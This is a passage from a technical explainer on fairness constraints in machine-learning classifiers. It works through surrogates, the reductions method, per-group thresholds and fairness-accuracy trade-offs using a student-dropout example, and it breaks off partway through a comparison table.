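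Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) describe this problem for flagging rates in *Fairness Constraints*. They also describe a second problem, which is that the rates are not convex functions of θ. Downhill steps lead to the best solution of a convex problem because it has a single valley, but a non-convex problem can have many valleys of different depths, and the steps may end in a shallower one.

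The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no prediction with a smooth function, called a surrogate. Let d be a student's distance from the decision boundary, positive for flagged students and negative for the rest. The flagging rate counts each student as 1 if d is positive and 0 if not. The simplest surrogate replaces that 1 or 0 with d itself.

Zafar and colleagues used this choice for demographic parity. They limited the covariance between group membership and d, which limits the difference between the groups' average signed distances. The problem stays convex, but two groups with the same average can still have different flagging rates. Suppose every student in the two-group example lies 1 unit from the boundary, except the 200 flagged students in B, who lie 5 units from it. The average signed distance is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in A and 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 = 0.2 in B. The covariance is zero, although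 the classifier flags 60% of A and 20% of B.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace both unfair and unstable results to people far from the boundary, like those 200 students. They recommend bounded surrogates, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, this sigmoid estimates the gap at 13 points, and one five times as steep estimates it at 39, close to the true 40. But a steep sigmoid is almost flat away from the boundary, which brings back the original difficulty, and sigmoids also make the problem non-convex. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) constrains such functions directly despite the non-convexity.

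Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) found in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a model can satisfy many common surrogate constraints and still be "surprisingly unfair". Anyone who trains with a surrogate therefore has to measure the actual rates afterwards.

### Covariance limits and penalties

To limit gaps in error rates, Zafar and colleagues changed the covariance so that only misclassified people contribute to it. For false negatives, each missed dropout has the value d, which is negative, and everyone else has the value 0. The constraint limits the difference between the two groups' averages of these values.

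The covariance can still be zero when the false negative rates differ. Suppose the 40 missed dropouts in A each lie 2 units on the wrong side of the boundary and the 80 in B each lie 1 unit past it. The distances total 80 in each group of 1,000, so the covariance is zero, but the false negative rates are 10% in A and 40% in B. The rates can differ even when every missed dropout lies at the same distance, because the average covers all students in the group, not just the dropouts. Sixty misses in each group would then satisfy the constraint, with false negative rates of 15% in A and 30% in B.

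Base rates were equal in the synthetic data that Zafar and colleagues used for their first tests, so this second distortion did not arise. Tightening the covariance limit brought false positive rates of 25% and 6% together, with a steady loss of accuracy. The results for two kinds of error depended on which group had more of each:

- One group had more false positives (30% against 14%) and the other more false negatives (31% against 12%). Constraining either rate closed both gaps.
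- One group had more of both (33% against 8%, and 26% against 12%). Constraining one rate could widen the gap in the other, and constraining both caused a large drop in accuracy.

An alternative to a constraint is a penalty, which adds the gap, multiplied by a weight, to the loss. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a constraint as a maximum level of unfairness and a penalty as a chosen trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They say that every penalty has a constraint with the same solution. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) limit that equivalence to convex problems, which excludes neural networks. A district that has promised a gap of at most five points can write that number into a constraint, but has to find the matching penalty weight by trial and error.

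Too large a weight can also reverse the gap. Nakamoto and colleagues penalize the amount by which a group's average score, among people with the outcome, falls below that of a reference group. The penalty keeps falling after the group's average passes the reference group's. With an extremely large weight, the model that minimizes the training objective gives everyone in the group a score of 1 and everyone in the reference group a score of 0. They avoid this by testing many weights on held-out data and choosing among them with a measure that counts only shortfalls.

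### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, replace the constrained problem with a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. Their constraints apply to the actual yes-or-no predictions, so they need no surrogate for the gap. For equal opportunity, the method works as follows:

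1. Write the condition as linear inequalities. Each group's true positive rate may lie at most ε above the rate for all students and at most ε below it, which makes four inequalities for two groups. Equalized odds needs eight.
2. Allow randomized classifiers. A randomized classifier Q picks one of several ordinary classifiers by chance for each prediction. Its error and its true positive rates are weighted averages of theirs, which makes the problem convex.
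3. Give each inequality k a price λ(k), which is zero or more, and add the priced violations to the error. The result is the Lagrangian: L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λ(k) × (gap(k) − ε).
4. Treat L as the stakes of a game. One player picks the classifier that makes L as small as possible at the current prices. The other raises the prices of violated inequalities, up to a cap on their total.
5. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing course. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds.

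Calibration and equal precision don't fit into step 1 because they are conditions on the people who get a given prediction, and that set of people changes with the classifier.

The fourth step is easy to carry out because each rate is an average over students, so the prices translate into a cost or a discount for each student. In the student example, flagging a dropout from group g changes the cost by

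λ(g) / p(g) − (λ(A) + λ(B)) / p

Here λ(g) is the penalty on group g's rate being too high minus the penalty on its being too low, p(g) is the share of all students who are in group g and drop out, and p is the share of all students who drop out, in either group. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can then look for the best classifier.

### One round on the student example

At the start the multipliers cancel out, and the best classifier flags the 800 students with a score of 0.6. The true positive rate is 80% overall and 60% in B, so the most violated inequality is the lower limit on B's rate. Suppose its multiplier rises to 0.15 and the others stay at zero. Then λ(B) is −0.15, and the shares are p(A) = 0.2, p(B) = 0.1 and p = 0.3. The penalty for flagging a dropout rises by 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 in A and falls by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in B. Other mistakes still have a penalty of 1 each.

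| Students | Cost of flagging them all | Cost of flagging none | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 0.6 (360 drop out, 240 stay) | 360 × 0.5 + 240 = 420 | 360 | Flag none |
| A, score 0.1 (40 drop out, 360 stay) | 40 × 0.5 + 360 = 380 | 40 | Flag none |
| B, score 0.6 (120 drop out, 80 stay) | −120 + 80 = −40 | 120 | Flag all |
| B, score 0.1 (80 drop out, 720 stay) | −80 + 720 = 640 | 80 | Flag none |

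The new classifier flags only the 200 high scorers in B. The true positive rates are now 0% in A and 60% in B, so the gap has reversed and the penalty must be reduced. It settles at 0.1, where the penalized error is the same whether or not the high scorers in A are flagged. The final classifier uses the first rule two thirds of the time and the second rule one third of the time. Its true positive rate is 60% in both groups, and its accuracy is 76%, compared with 78% without the constraint. It catches 120 fewer dropouts in A than the unconstrained classifier and the same number in B.

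Because of the randomization, two students in A with identical records can get different predictions. Without it, the district could reach exact equality here only by flagging everyone or no one. Agarwal and colleagues offer a variant that tries a grid of penalties for violating the constraint and returns a single non-randomized classifier, which may be less accurate or violate the constraint slightly.

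### What the method guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, on new people from the same population, the final classifier is nearly as accurate as the best randomized classifier that meets the constraint. For most types of model, the shortfall in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The gap between groups can also exceed its limit, and this excess shrinks more slowly because it depends on the number of examples in each group with the relevant outcome. With 2,000 students but only 200 dropouts in B, the guarantee on B's true positive rate is about three times as loose as the one on accuracy.

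The proof assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best classifier for every set of penalty weights, which practical algorithms only approximate. Its worst-case guarantee is also weak. For equalized odds with two groups, a penalty cap of 10 and a stopping tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm could take up to 35 million rounds and still exceed the allowed gap by about ten percentage points, not counting sampling error. In practice, the algorithm checks after each round whether it can stop.

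Experiments give better reason to trust the method. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on data about incomes, rearrests, bar exams and occupations, and compared it with changing the training data beforehand and with adjusting a finished model's outputs. Their method matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Nearly every approach removed much of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch census data about occupations.

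### When the model cannot see the group

Training a model under a fairness constraint requires data on each person's group, but the finished model can make predictions without it. This matters where the law forbids using race or sex in a decision, or where an institution does not collect that information from applicants. Adjusting thresholds by group, the subject of the next section, requires knowing the person's group for every prediction.

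A constraint can reduce accuracy much more when the model isn't given the group. Suppose the district's model is given only whether a student's records indicate a risk of 0.6 or 0.1. If it flags a share u of the high scorers and a share v of the low scorers, the true positive rate is 0.9u + 0.1v in A and 0.6u + 0.4v in B. The gap is 0.3 × (u − v), which is zero only if u = v. Flagging then doesn't depend on the records, and the most accurate choice is to flag nobody, for an accuracy of 70%. A model that is also given the group reaches 76% under the same constraint. If the district accepts a gap of ten points, accuracy is 72.7% without the group and 76.7% with it.

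Most real records contain more than two values, and some of them, such as a postcode, partly reveal the group. Withholding group membership from the model then reduces accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues lost about 5% more accuracy on synthetic data when they withheld it. Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the group as an input, so their experiments don't measure this loss.

### Weights instead of predictions

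Boosting builds a classifier from many simple rules. AdaBoost, its classic form, trains each new rule with more weight on the people whom earlier rules got wrong. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) adjust these weights before training each rule. For equal opportunity, they make the smallest change that gives people with the outcome about the same total weight in both groups. Each rule's share of the final vote still depends on its errors under the unadjusted weights.

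Asiaee and Aryan stress that this constrains the training weights, not the predictions. In the first round of the student example, exact balance multiplies the weight of each dropout by 0.71 in A and 1.41 in B. Among the high scorers in A, the dropouts then have a total weight of 255 and the students who stay have 240, so the rule still flags A's high scorers. The other predictions don't change either, so the 30-point gap remains.

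The results varied widely. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the gap in true positive rates in percentage points, averaged over ten random splits of the data. The groups are women and men for income and credit, and Black and white defendants for rearrest.

| Method | Income | Credit risk | Rearrest (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 85.4%, 18.5 | 74.5%, 9.7 | 66.9%, 18.8 |
| Reweighting once, before training | 85.3%, 11.5 | 74.9%, 5.7 | 66.2%, 17.9 |
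| Adjusted weights in every round, ε = 0.10 | 80.4%, 2.9 | 73.5%, 6.3 | 66.0%, 16.9 |
| Reductions method, ε = 0.05 | 76.1%, 0.0 | 70.0%, 0.0 | 58.6%, 5.0 |

On the income data, adjusting the weights removed most of the gap but lowered accuracy by five points. Reweighting once, a simpler method, removed over a third of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the difference may come from training length, because the adjusted version stopped after about five rounds and AdaBoost ran for 100. A comparison with AdaBoost stopped equally early would separate the effect of adjusting the weights from the effect of shorter training.

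On the income and credit data, the reductions method's accuracy was identical in all ten splits, and its gap was always zero. A model that gave everyone the same answer would produce the same pattern, so the method's poor results here are weak evidence of how it performs when it works properly.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove a bound on the training error. It applies only if each rule's edge (how far its accuracy exceeds that of a coin flip) is larger than a "fairness cost" that grows as the weights move. In their detailed run on the income data, with ε = 0.25, the edge averaged 0.133 and the fairness cost 0.326, so the bound doesn't apply to that run.

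### Neural networks and small batches

Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of examples, since processing all the data at every step would take too long. A batch gives a reasonable estimate of the average loss but a poor one of the gap in true positive rates. A batch of 64 from the 2,000 students contains about 13 dropouts from A and 6 from B, and its gap typically differs from the true value of 30 points by about 20. Even a model with equal rates would show a gap in most batches, so training would keep correcting gaps that don't exist.

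Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared algorithms designed for noisy constraints. None of the algorithms they reviewed comes with a proof that it works for neural networks in general. They tested four:

- The augmented Lagrangian method puts a price on violations, as the reductions method does, and adds a penalty on their square.
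- A smoothed version also keeps the parameters close to their recent average.
- The switching subgradient method estimates the gap before each step. If the gap is within tolerance, the step reduces the loss; otherwise it reduces the gap.
- Stochastic Ghost combines steps calculated from batches of different, randomly chosen sizes, so that some of the errors cancel.

The task was to predict whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000, using census records of 17,917 people. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people, rather than the difference in error rates, because loss changes smoothly. The gap in the table is the average distance, over ten runs, between each group's true and false positive rates and the mean rates of the two groups.

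| Method | Gap in training data | Gap in new data | Errors in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.124 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 0.128 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.139 | 0.168 | 21.2% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.103 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.112 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.091 | 0.108 | 22.3% |

The smoothed method did best, cutting the gap in new data by about 30% for 1.4 points more errors, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The switching method shows the weakness of constraining the loss. Kliachkin and colleagues write that it satisfied the constraint best, yet its gap in error rates was larger than with no constraint at all. (Elsewhere they explain its poor fairness by settings that favoured a low loss over the constraint, which is hard to square with that.)

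In a second test, with five groups defined by marital status in Virginia, a penalty worked about as well as the constrained methods. But its results depended heavily on the penalty weight, which took many preliminary runs to choose. The model trained with the penalty met every limit on the training data, but on new data it eventually violated the limit for divorced people.

These algorithms allow some gap between groups, whereas Barthakur and Chamon study constraints that require a gap of exactly zero. Earlier guarantees for constrained learning do not cover this case, and approximating it with a very small allowed gap can make the calculation numerically unstable. Barthakur and Chamon's algorithm gives each constraint a multiplier that determines how the gap counts in the training objective. The multiplier can be positive or negative, depending on which group is ahead. Training alternates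 between improving the model with the current multipliers and adjusting each multiplier in proportion to the remaining gap.

Barthakur and Chamon prove that this method comes close to the best constrained model if the model is flexible enough and there is plenty of data. A flexible model can behave like one classifier for some people and like another for the rest, which has the same effect as randomization in the reductions method. Their theorem assumes continuous functions, so it covers a surrogate for error rates, not the rates themselves.

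### Gaps that return on new data

A large network can learn to predict every training example correctly. The true positive rate is then 100% and the false positive rate 0% in every group, so any constraint on error rates is already met and has no effect on training. The network still makes errors on new people, and nothing in training has limited how much the error rates differ between groups. To detect a gap, the district would have to measure each group's error rates on students whose records it kept out of training.

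Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured a milder form of this on COMPAS data, comparing women and men. They trained networks normally and with three penalties against unequal predictions. In all cases, the gap between predictions for women and men was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when training data were scarce. Some of the penalties increased this difference between new and training data, sometimes doubling it.

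In their theory, the possible increase in the gap for demographic parity is smallest when both groups supply the same number of examples. For equalized odds, the increase depends on the number of examples in the smallest combination of group and outcome, which in the student example is the 200 dropouts in group B.

Drawing half of every training batch from each group can narrow the gap in average predictions between groups. With 2,500 training examples, it reduced the gap between women and men on new data from 2.6 to 0.3 percentage points for one fairness penalty and from 9.8 to 0.8 for another, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for a third. With only 250 examples, the first penalty's gap fell from 5.6 to 4.2. Balanced batches are easy to try, but these results are for demographic parity, and gaps in error rates may respond differently.

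### Small and overlapping groups

A classifier can satisfy a constraint on a few large groups and still perform unequally across their combinations. Suppose it identifies 90% of the dropouts among Black girls and white boys but only 50% among Black boys and white girls, and the four groups have equally many dropouts. The true positive rate is then 70% for Black students, white students, girls and boys, so the classifier exactly satisfies both a constraint on race and one on sex.

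Combinations of protected attributes can be constrained as well. In the reductions method, extra constraints add few rounds, because the bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Kearns and others extended an early version of the method in 2018 to protect combinations of attributes. When there are too many groups to list, the player who sets the penalty weights has to search for the group with the largest violation, which can itself be a hard learning problem. Multicalibration, described earlier, has the same difficulty.

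Small groups are a harder problem than the number of constraints. If a group has 200 dropouts and the classifier correctly identifies 60% of them, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 7 points. With 20 dropouts, it is about 21 points. A tight constraint on such a small group mostly makes the model fit chance variation. Kliachkin and colleagues released software that can define up to 5.7 billion groups from US census data, but the underlying survey goes to only about 3.5 million households a year, so nearly all of those groups must be empty.

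Developers also have to choose how to combine unfairness across groups. Nakamoto and colleagues compare three ways and find no consensus on this choice. Suppose the true positive rate is 2 points too low for a group of 900 patients and 20 points too low for a group of 100. An average weighted by group size gives 3.8 points, an average that counts both groups equally gives 11, and the maximum is 20. The weighted average can stay low even if the model performs badly for the small group, while the maximum doesn't change when results improve only for the large group.

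One method gives each group its own penalty weight and lets people belong to several groups. Researchers used it to predict which patients with chronic kidney disease would progress to kidney failure, where a missed case can delay treatment. They penalized low true positive rates for Black, Asian and non-white Hispanic patients, and report substantially smaller gaps in this rate for multiple groups with no appreciable loss in overall fit.

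## Separate thresholds and the price of a constraint

Constrained training searches for a good model among many candidates. A district that knew every student's true risk and group could instead directly write down the most accurate classifier that meets a constraint. This classifier flags students whose risk is above a threshold that differs between groups. The district could then calculate the accuracy lost to the constraint by subtracting this classifier's accuracy from that of the best unconstrained classifier.

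### Deriving the thresholds

Let r be a student's true risk. A flag is correct with probability r, and leaving the student unflagged is correct with probability 1 − r. Flagging the student therefore adds r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 correct predictions on average. Without a constraint, the most accurate rule flags every student with a risk above 0.5.

Equal opportunity links the two groups. Group A has 400 future dropouts, so flagging one of its students raises A's true positive rate by r/400 on average. Group B has 200, so a flag there raises B's rate by r/200. In the student example A's rate is the higher one. Let λ be a price, in correct predictions, on the amount by which A's rate exceeds B's. A flag is then worth its price if

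- in A: 2r − 1 − λr/400 > 0, which means r > 1/(2 − λ/400)
- in B: 2r − 1 + λr/200 > 0, which means r > 1/(2 + λ/200)

Raising λ from zero raises the threshold in A and lowers it in B. At λ = 133, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.375. A's high scorers now have scores exactly at the group's threshold, so the district can flag any share of them without changing the penalized total. Flagging a random two thirds of them closes the gap by matching B's true positive rate of 60%. This is the same classifier that the reductions method found, with an accuracy of 76% instead of 78%.

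This classifier maximizes the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for the gap in rates between groups. The penalty is zero for any classifier with equal rates, including this one, so no other classifier with equal rates can make more correct predictions.

The district could instead close the gap by flagging low scorers in B. Raising B's rate by one point would require flagging 20 of them. Of these, 2 would drop out and 18 would stay, so the district would make 16 fewer correct predictions overall. Lowering A's rate by one point loses only 1.3 correct predictions. The most accurate way to close the gap is therefore to withdraw flags from A, though there may be moral objections to withdrawing help at random.

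Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived thresholds of this kind for equal opportunity and demographic parity. They also expressed the loss from the constraint as a sum over the people whose predictions change. When the loss is measured in accuracy, changing the prediction for someone with risk r reduces the expected number of correct predictions by |2r − 1|, which is close to zero when r is near 0.5. In the example, 200 students with a risk of 0.6 lose their flags, and each change reduces the expected number of correct predictions by 0.2. The total is 40 fewer correct predictions out of 2,000, or two percentage points of accuracy.

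Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, give explicit thresholds for any allowed gap between groups, and also cover equal false positive rates and equalized odds. Equalized odds imposes two constraints, one on each error rate, but each group still needs only a single threshold on risk. Their proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which describes the most powerful statistical test with a limited rate of false alarms. They add that randomization is necessary when many people can have exactly the same risk, as in the student example. When risks are spread smoothly, two fixed thresholds are enough for equal opportunity.

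### When the classifier doesn't know the group

Menon and Williamson's result also covers a classifier that never receives the group as an input. The correction to the threshold then depends on the probability that a person with given records belongs to each group. For equal opportunity, this probability is calculated only among people who have the outcome. In the example, 360 of the 480 dropouts with a high score are in A, so a dropout with a high score is 75% likely to be in A.

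This method is less targeted because removing flags from high scorers lowers B's true positive rate as well as A's. Closing the gap by one point therefore means 5.3 fewer correct predictions, instead of 1.3. Closing all 30 points lowers accuracy to 70%, the figure from the previous section.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, use the same idea to adjust trained models. They score each person's prediction by taking the effect that changing it would have on the gap and dividing by the model's confidence in it. Changing the highest-scoring predictions first removes the most unfairness for each unit of accuracy lost. The method extends to equalized odds. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends threshold corrections to several sensitive features at once.

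### Equalized odds on the two groups' curves

Hardt and colleagues solved the problem for equalized odds geometrically. An ROC curve plots a score's true positive rate against its false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. The two scores in the student example allow three rules without randomization:

| Rule | False positive rate in A, B | True positive rate in A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
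| Flag scores of 0.6 | 40%, 10% | 90%, 60% |
| Flag everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Choosing at random between two neighbouring rules can produce any point on the straight line between them. A's true positive rate therefore rises by 2.25 percentage points for each percentage point of false positive rate until the curve reaches (40%, 90%). B's rises by 6 points for each point until (10%, 60%), and by only 0.44 after that.

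Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, and a group can reach only points on or below its own curve. The best available points therefore lie on whichever curve is lower. A's curve is lower up to the point where the two cross, at a false positive rate of 30.8% and a true positive rate of 69.2%, and B's is lower after that. Hardt and colleagues write that the group with the worst performance determines the performance of the whole classifier.

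To reach the crossing point, the district would flag ten thirteenths of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and three thirteenths of B's low scorers. Since 30% of all students drop out, accuracy at any shared point is

accuracy = 0.3 × true positive rate + 0.7 × (1 − false positive rate)

This gives an accuracy of 69.2% at the crossing point, 30% if the district flags everyone and 70% if it flags no one. Because the formula is linear, the maximum must be at one of these three corners, so the most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds exactly is to flag no one.

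Here is the most accurate classifier under each condition:

| Condition, met exactly | Flagged in A, B | True positive rate in A, B | False positive rate in A, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600, 200 | 90%, 60% | 40%, 10% | 78% |
| Equal opportunity | 400, 200 | 60%, 60% | 27%, 10% | 76% |
| Demographic parity | 200, 200 | 30%, 60% | 13%, 10% | 74% |
| Equal false positive rates | 150, 200 | 22.5%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 73.5% |
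| Equalized odds | 0, 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 70% |

### What accuracy leaves out

Flagging no one is 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the crossing point, even though it makes a dropout-prevention programme useless. This happens because accuracy counts a missed dropout and a needless flag as equally bad. Flagging more students raises accuracy only where the shared curve gains more than 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 points of true positive rate for each point of false positive rate, and A's curve gains only 2.25.

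If a missed dropout counted only slightly more than a needless flag, 1.04 times as much, the best complying rule would change from flagging no one to using the crossing point, where the programme would flag 415 of the 600 dropouts.

Suppose a missed dropout counts as two needless flags, a modest weight for a school that runs such a programme. The original classifier then has a weighted error of 2 × 120 + 320 = 560, compared with 800 at the crossing point and 1,200 for flagging no one. Equalized odds still increases the weighted error substantially, but the programme finds 69% of dropouts under the constraint, compared with 80% without it. A district should therefore decide how much weight to give each type of error before it measures how much a constraint increases the total. The threshold formulas also work with unequal weights if they start from a threshold other than 0.5.

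### The Pareto frontier

Few districts need a gap of exactly zero. The Pareto frontier is the set of classifiers whose accuracy cannot rise without widening the gap between groups. For the student example, with the group known, it looks like this:

| Largest gap allowed | Accuracy under equal opportunity | Accuracy under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 78% | 78% |
| 20 points | 77.3% | 76.5% |
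| 10 points | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 5 points | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| 0 points | 76% | 70% |

Under equalized odds, reducing the gap from 30 points to about 11.5 loses 3 correct predictions per point. Below that, each point loses 9, because the limit on true positive rates also begins to bind and B has to give up flags too. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for conditions like these, each further reduction loses more correct predictions as the gap shrinks, or at least no fewer. The equal opportunity column falls in a straight line only because every student who loses a flag has the same risk. With a realistic spread of risks, the first predictions to change would be those near the threshold, where changes barely reduce accuracy.

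This is a practical argument for allowing some gap between groups. A district that allowed a ten-point gap under equalized odds would keep more than half of the accuracy it would lose under exact equality, and its classifier would find 272 dropouts instead of none.

### Estimating the frontier from data

Nobody knows students' true risks, so a real district has to estimate the frontier. One common approach is to randomly flip some of a trained classifier's yes-or-no predictions. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) shows that frontiers drawn this way are too low. If the ROC curves have the usual shape, combining random flips with new thresholds gives higher accuracy for the same gap. Other methods can therefore appear to beat a frontier that is supposed to be the best possible.

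Chai and colleagues instead treat the true positive and true negative rates of the two groups as four unknowns. Accuracy and the gaps are simple functions of these rates, so a computer can quickly find the rates that give the highest accuracy for a given gap. They also require that overall accuracy not exceed that of an ordinarily trained model, and that accuracy in each group not exceed the best that ordinary training achieves for that group, either on everyone's data or on that group's alone.

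The result is an upper bound, and it can be loose. In the student example, the maximum overall accuracy under equalized odds is 70%, but these limits permit 78%, which makes it look as if the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy. The 78% comes from a true positive rate of 36% and a false positive rate of 4% in both groups, with accuracy of 72% in A and 84% in B. A can't achieve those rates, because its ROC curve reaches a true positive rate of only 9% at a false positive rate of 4%. Anyone who uses such a frontier to judge a model should check whether the rates on it lie within each group's ROC curve.

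Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, start from the thresholds. They need only each person's group and a soft label, which is an estimate of the person's risk. They don't need the person's records or a new model. Without a constraint, the lowest possible error rate is the average of r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. In the student example that is (800 × 0.4 + 1,200 × 0.1)/2,000 = 22%, which matches the accuracy of 78%. With a constraint, the method works as follows:

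1. Split the soft labels into two sets.
2. Pick a price λ and use one set to calculate the threshold for each group.
3. Use the other set to estimate the error rate and the gap at those thresholds.
4. Raise or lower λ, halving the range each time, until the gap matches the target.

Sharma and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, if the soft labels are correct and risks are spread smoothly. They also compared their curve with several existing methods on real datasets. At a given gap, the curve generally showed a lower error rate than those methods, as expected of a theoretical limit, except for one method that optimizes a different bound. The pattern also held when the risk estimates came from a simple model fitted to income data.

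That last test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method assumes the risk estimates are accurate. If a model gave a score of 0.9 to students whose true risk is 0.6, the method would predict a 10% error rate from flagging them, but the actual rate would be 40%. A curve computed from overconfident scores overstates what is achievable, so even good methods will fall short of it. A district should check calibration in each group before using this method.

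### Adjusting a finished model

The threshold result suggests a simple procedure called post-processing, which is to train the best possible risk model without any constraint and then choose thresholds for each group. Hardt and colleagues give the theoretical reason why this can work. Suppose a classifier uses a student's full records. If those records are replaced with the records of a random student who has the same true risk and belongs to the same group, then on average neither the accuracy nor the error rates of either group change. A classifier that uses only true risk and group can therefore match the accuracy and error rates of one that uses the full records.

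They also bound the loss when the scores are imperfect. If each group's true and false positive rates at every threshold are within one percentage point of the rates the true risks would give, post-processing loses at most about 2.8 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best classifier that meets the constraint.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, argue that post-processing can fail badly. In their counterexample, half of all people have the outcome. For one choice of numbers, group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and a single item in the records matches it 90% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, group membership and the item are unrelated. The most accurate classifier predicts from group alone, so it flags everyone in one group and no one in the other. Post-processing can use only this prediction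 and the group, so under equalized odds it can do no better than a constant answer, which is right half the time. A classifier that used only the item would satisfy equalized odds and be right 90% of the time.

The failure comes from discarding the risk scores. In the same example, people in the high-risk group have a risk of 0.99 or 0.68, depending on the records, and people in the other group have a risk of 0.32 or 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 for the high-risk group and 0.2 for the other recovers the 90% classifier exactly. Woodworth and colleagues accept that post-processing is optimal when it starts from the true risks.

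Their second example, which is harder to dismiss, is a model that may use only one input, perhaps because the district wants a rule that fits on a card. Training would select group membership as that input even if the model were trained to estimate risk, and no threshold could then recover the information in the records. Simple models and small datasets can create milder versions of this problem. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend applying an approximate constraint during training and correcting the remaining gap afterwards with fresh data. They also prove that finding the best constrained classifier is computationally intractable in general, so training under a constraint is not guaranteed to reach the optimum either.

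### The large comparison

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether such failures occur in practice. (Hardt had co-written the 2016 paper that proposed the method.) They trained 11,000 models in 11 settings on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records, mostly from the US census. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance. They compared the method with others, including the reductions method from the previous section and methods that alter the training data.

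Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers required exact equality from post-processing but allowed other methods a small gap between groups, which can preserve a lot of accuracy. They also compared methods with different underlying models, so a method could do better only because its model predicted better.

They address the second problem with "unprocessing". To measure how good the risk scores are in a model trained under a constraint, they choose the group thresholds that make the model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They then pick the model with the highest accuracy after this step, apply the best thresholds for each level of slack, and compare the result with every other model on new data.

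Post-processing that one model matched or beat all the others at every level of slack, within the margin of error. It also took much less time, since the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

On three of the five main census tasks, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that such methods helped by producing better risk scores, and suggest extra computation as one possible reason. Fairness methods may therefore still be useful in training. Their result shows that separate thresholds on the best available scores are hard to beat, whether or not the model was trained with a fairness method.

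The evidence covers large tables of records, where standard methods probably estimate the true risks closely. It doesn't cover images or text, and a district with 2,000 students has far less data than the smallest of these datasets. Post-processing is the sensible default for a district that has many years of records from a whole state and is allowed to use group membership for each prediction.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, combine the two approaches. They train a model so that many people lie close to the decision boundary of its fairest version, where later threshold changes affect accuracy most. An institution can then change the permitted gap without retraining. In their experiments, the method did better than ordinary post-processing and about as well as constrained training. They tested demographic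 parity, so their results don't contradict Cruz and Hardt's finding, which concerns error rates.

### Several conditions at once

Adding conditions can make the price much higher. Chai and colleagues prove that if base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. A group with base rate p has a flagging rate of

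p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

If both groups have the same error rates but different values of p, their flagging rates can be equal only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. Dropouts and other students are then equally likely to be flagged, so a flag gives no information about who will drop out.

Requiring conditions to hold only approximately again makes the problem less severe. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, search for the best point under each group's ROC curve that approximately meets several conditions, then reach those points with separate thresholds and some random changes. They aimed for gaps between groups of at most five points in flagging rates, both error rates, and precision. The table compares their results with those of a method by Xian and Zhao that targets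 equalized odds alone. The last column is the gap in the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who have the outcome.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Gap in flagging rate | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in precision | Gap in false omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no constraint | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | 67% | 10 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
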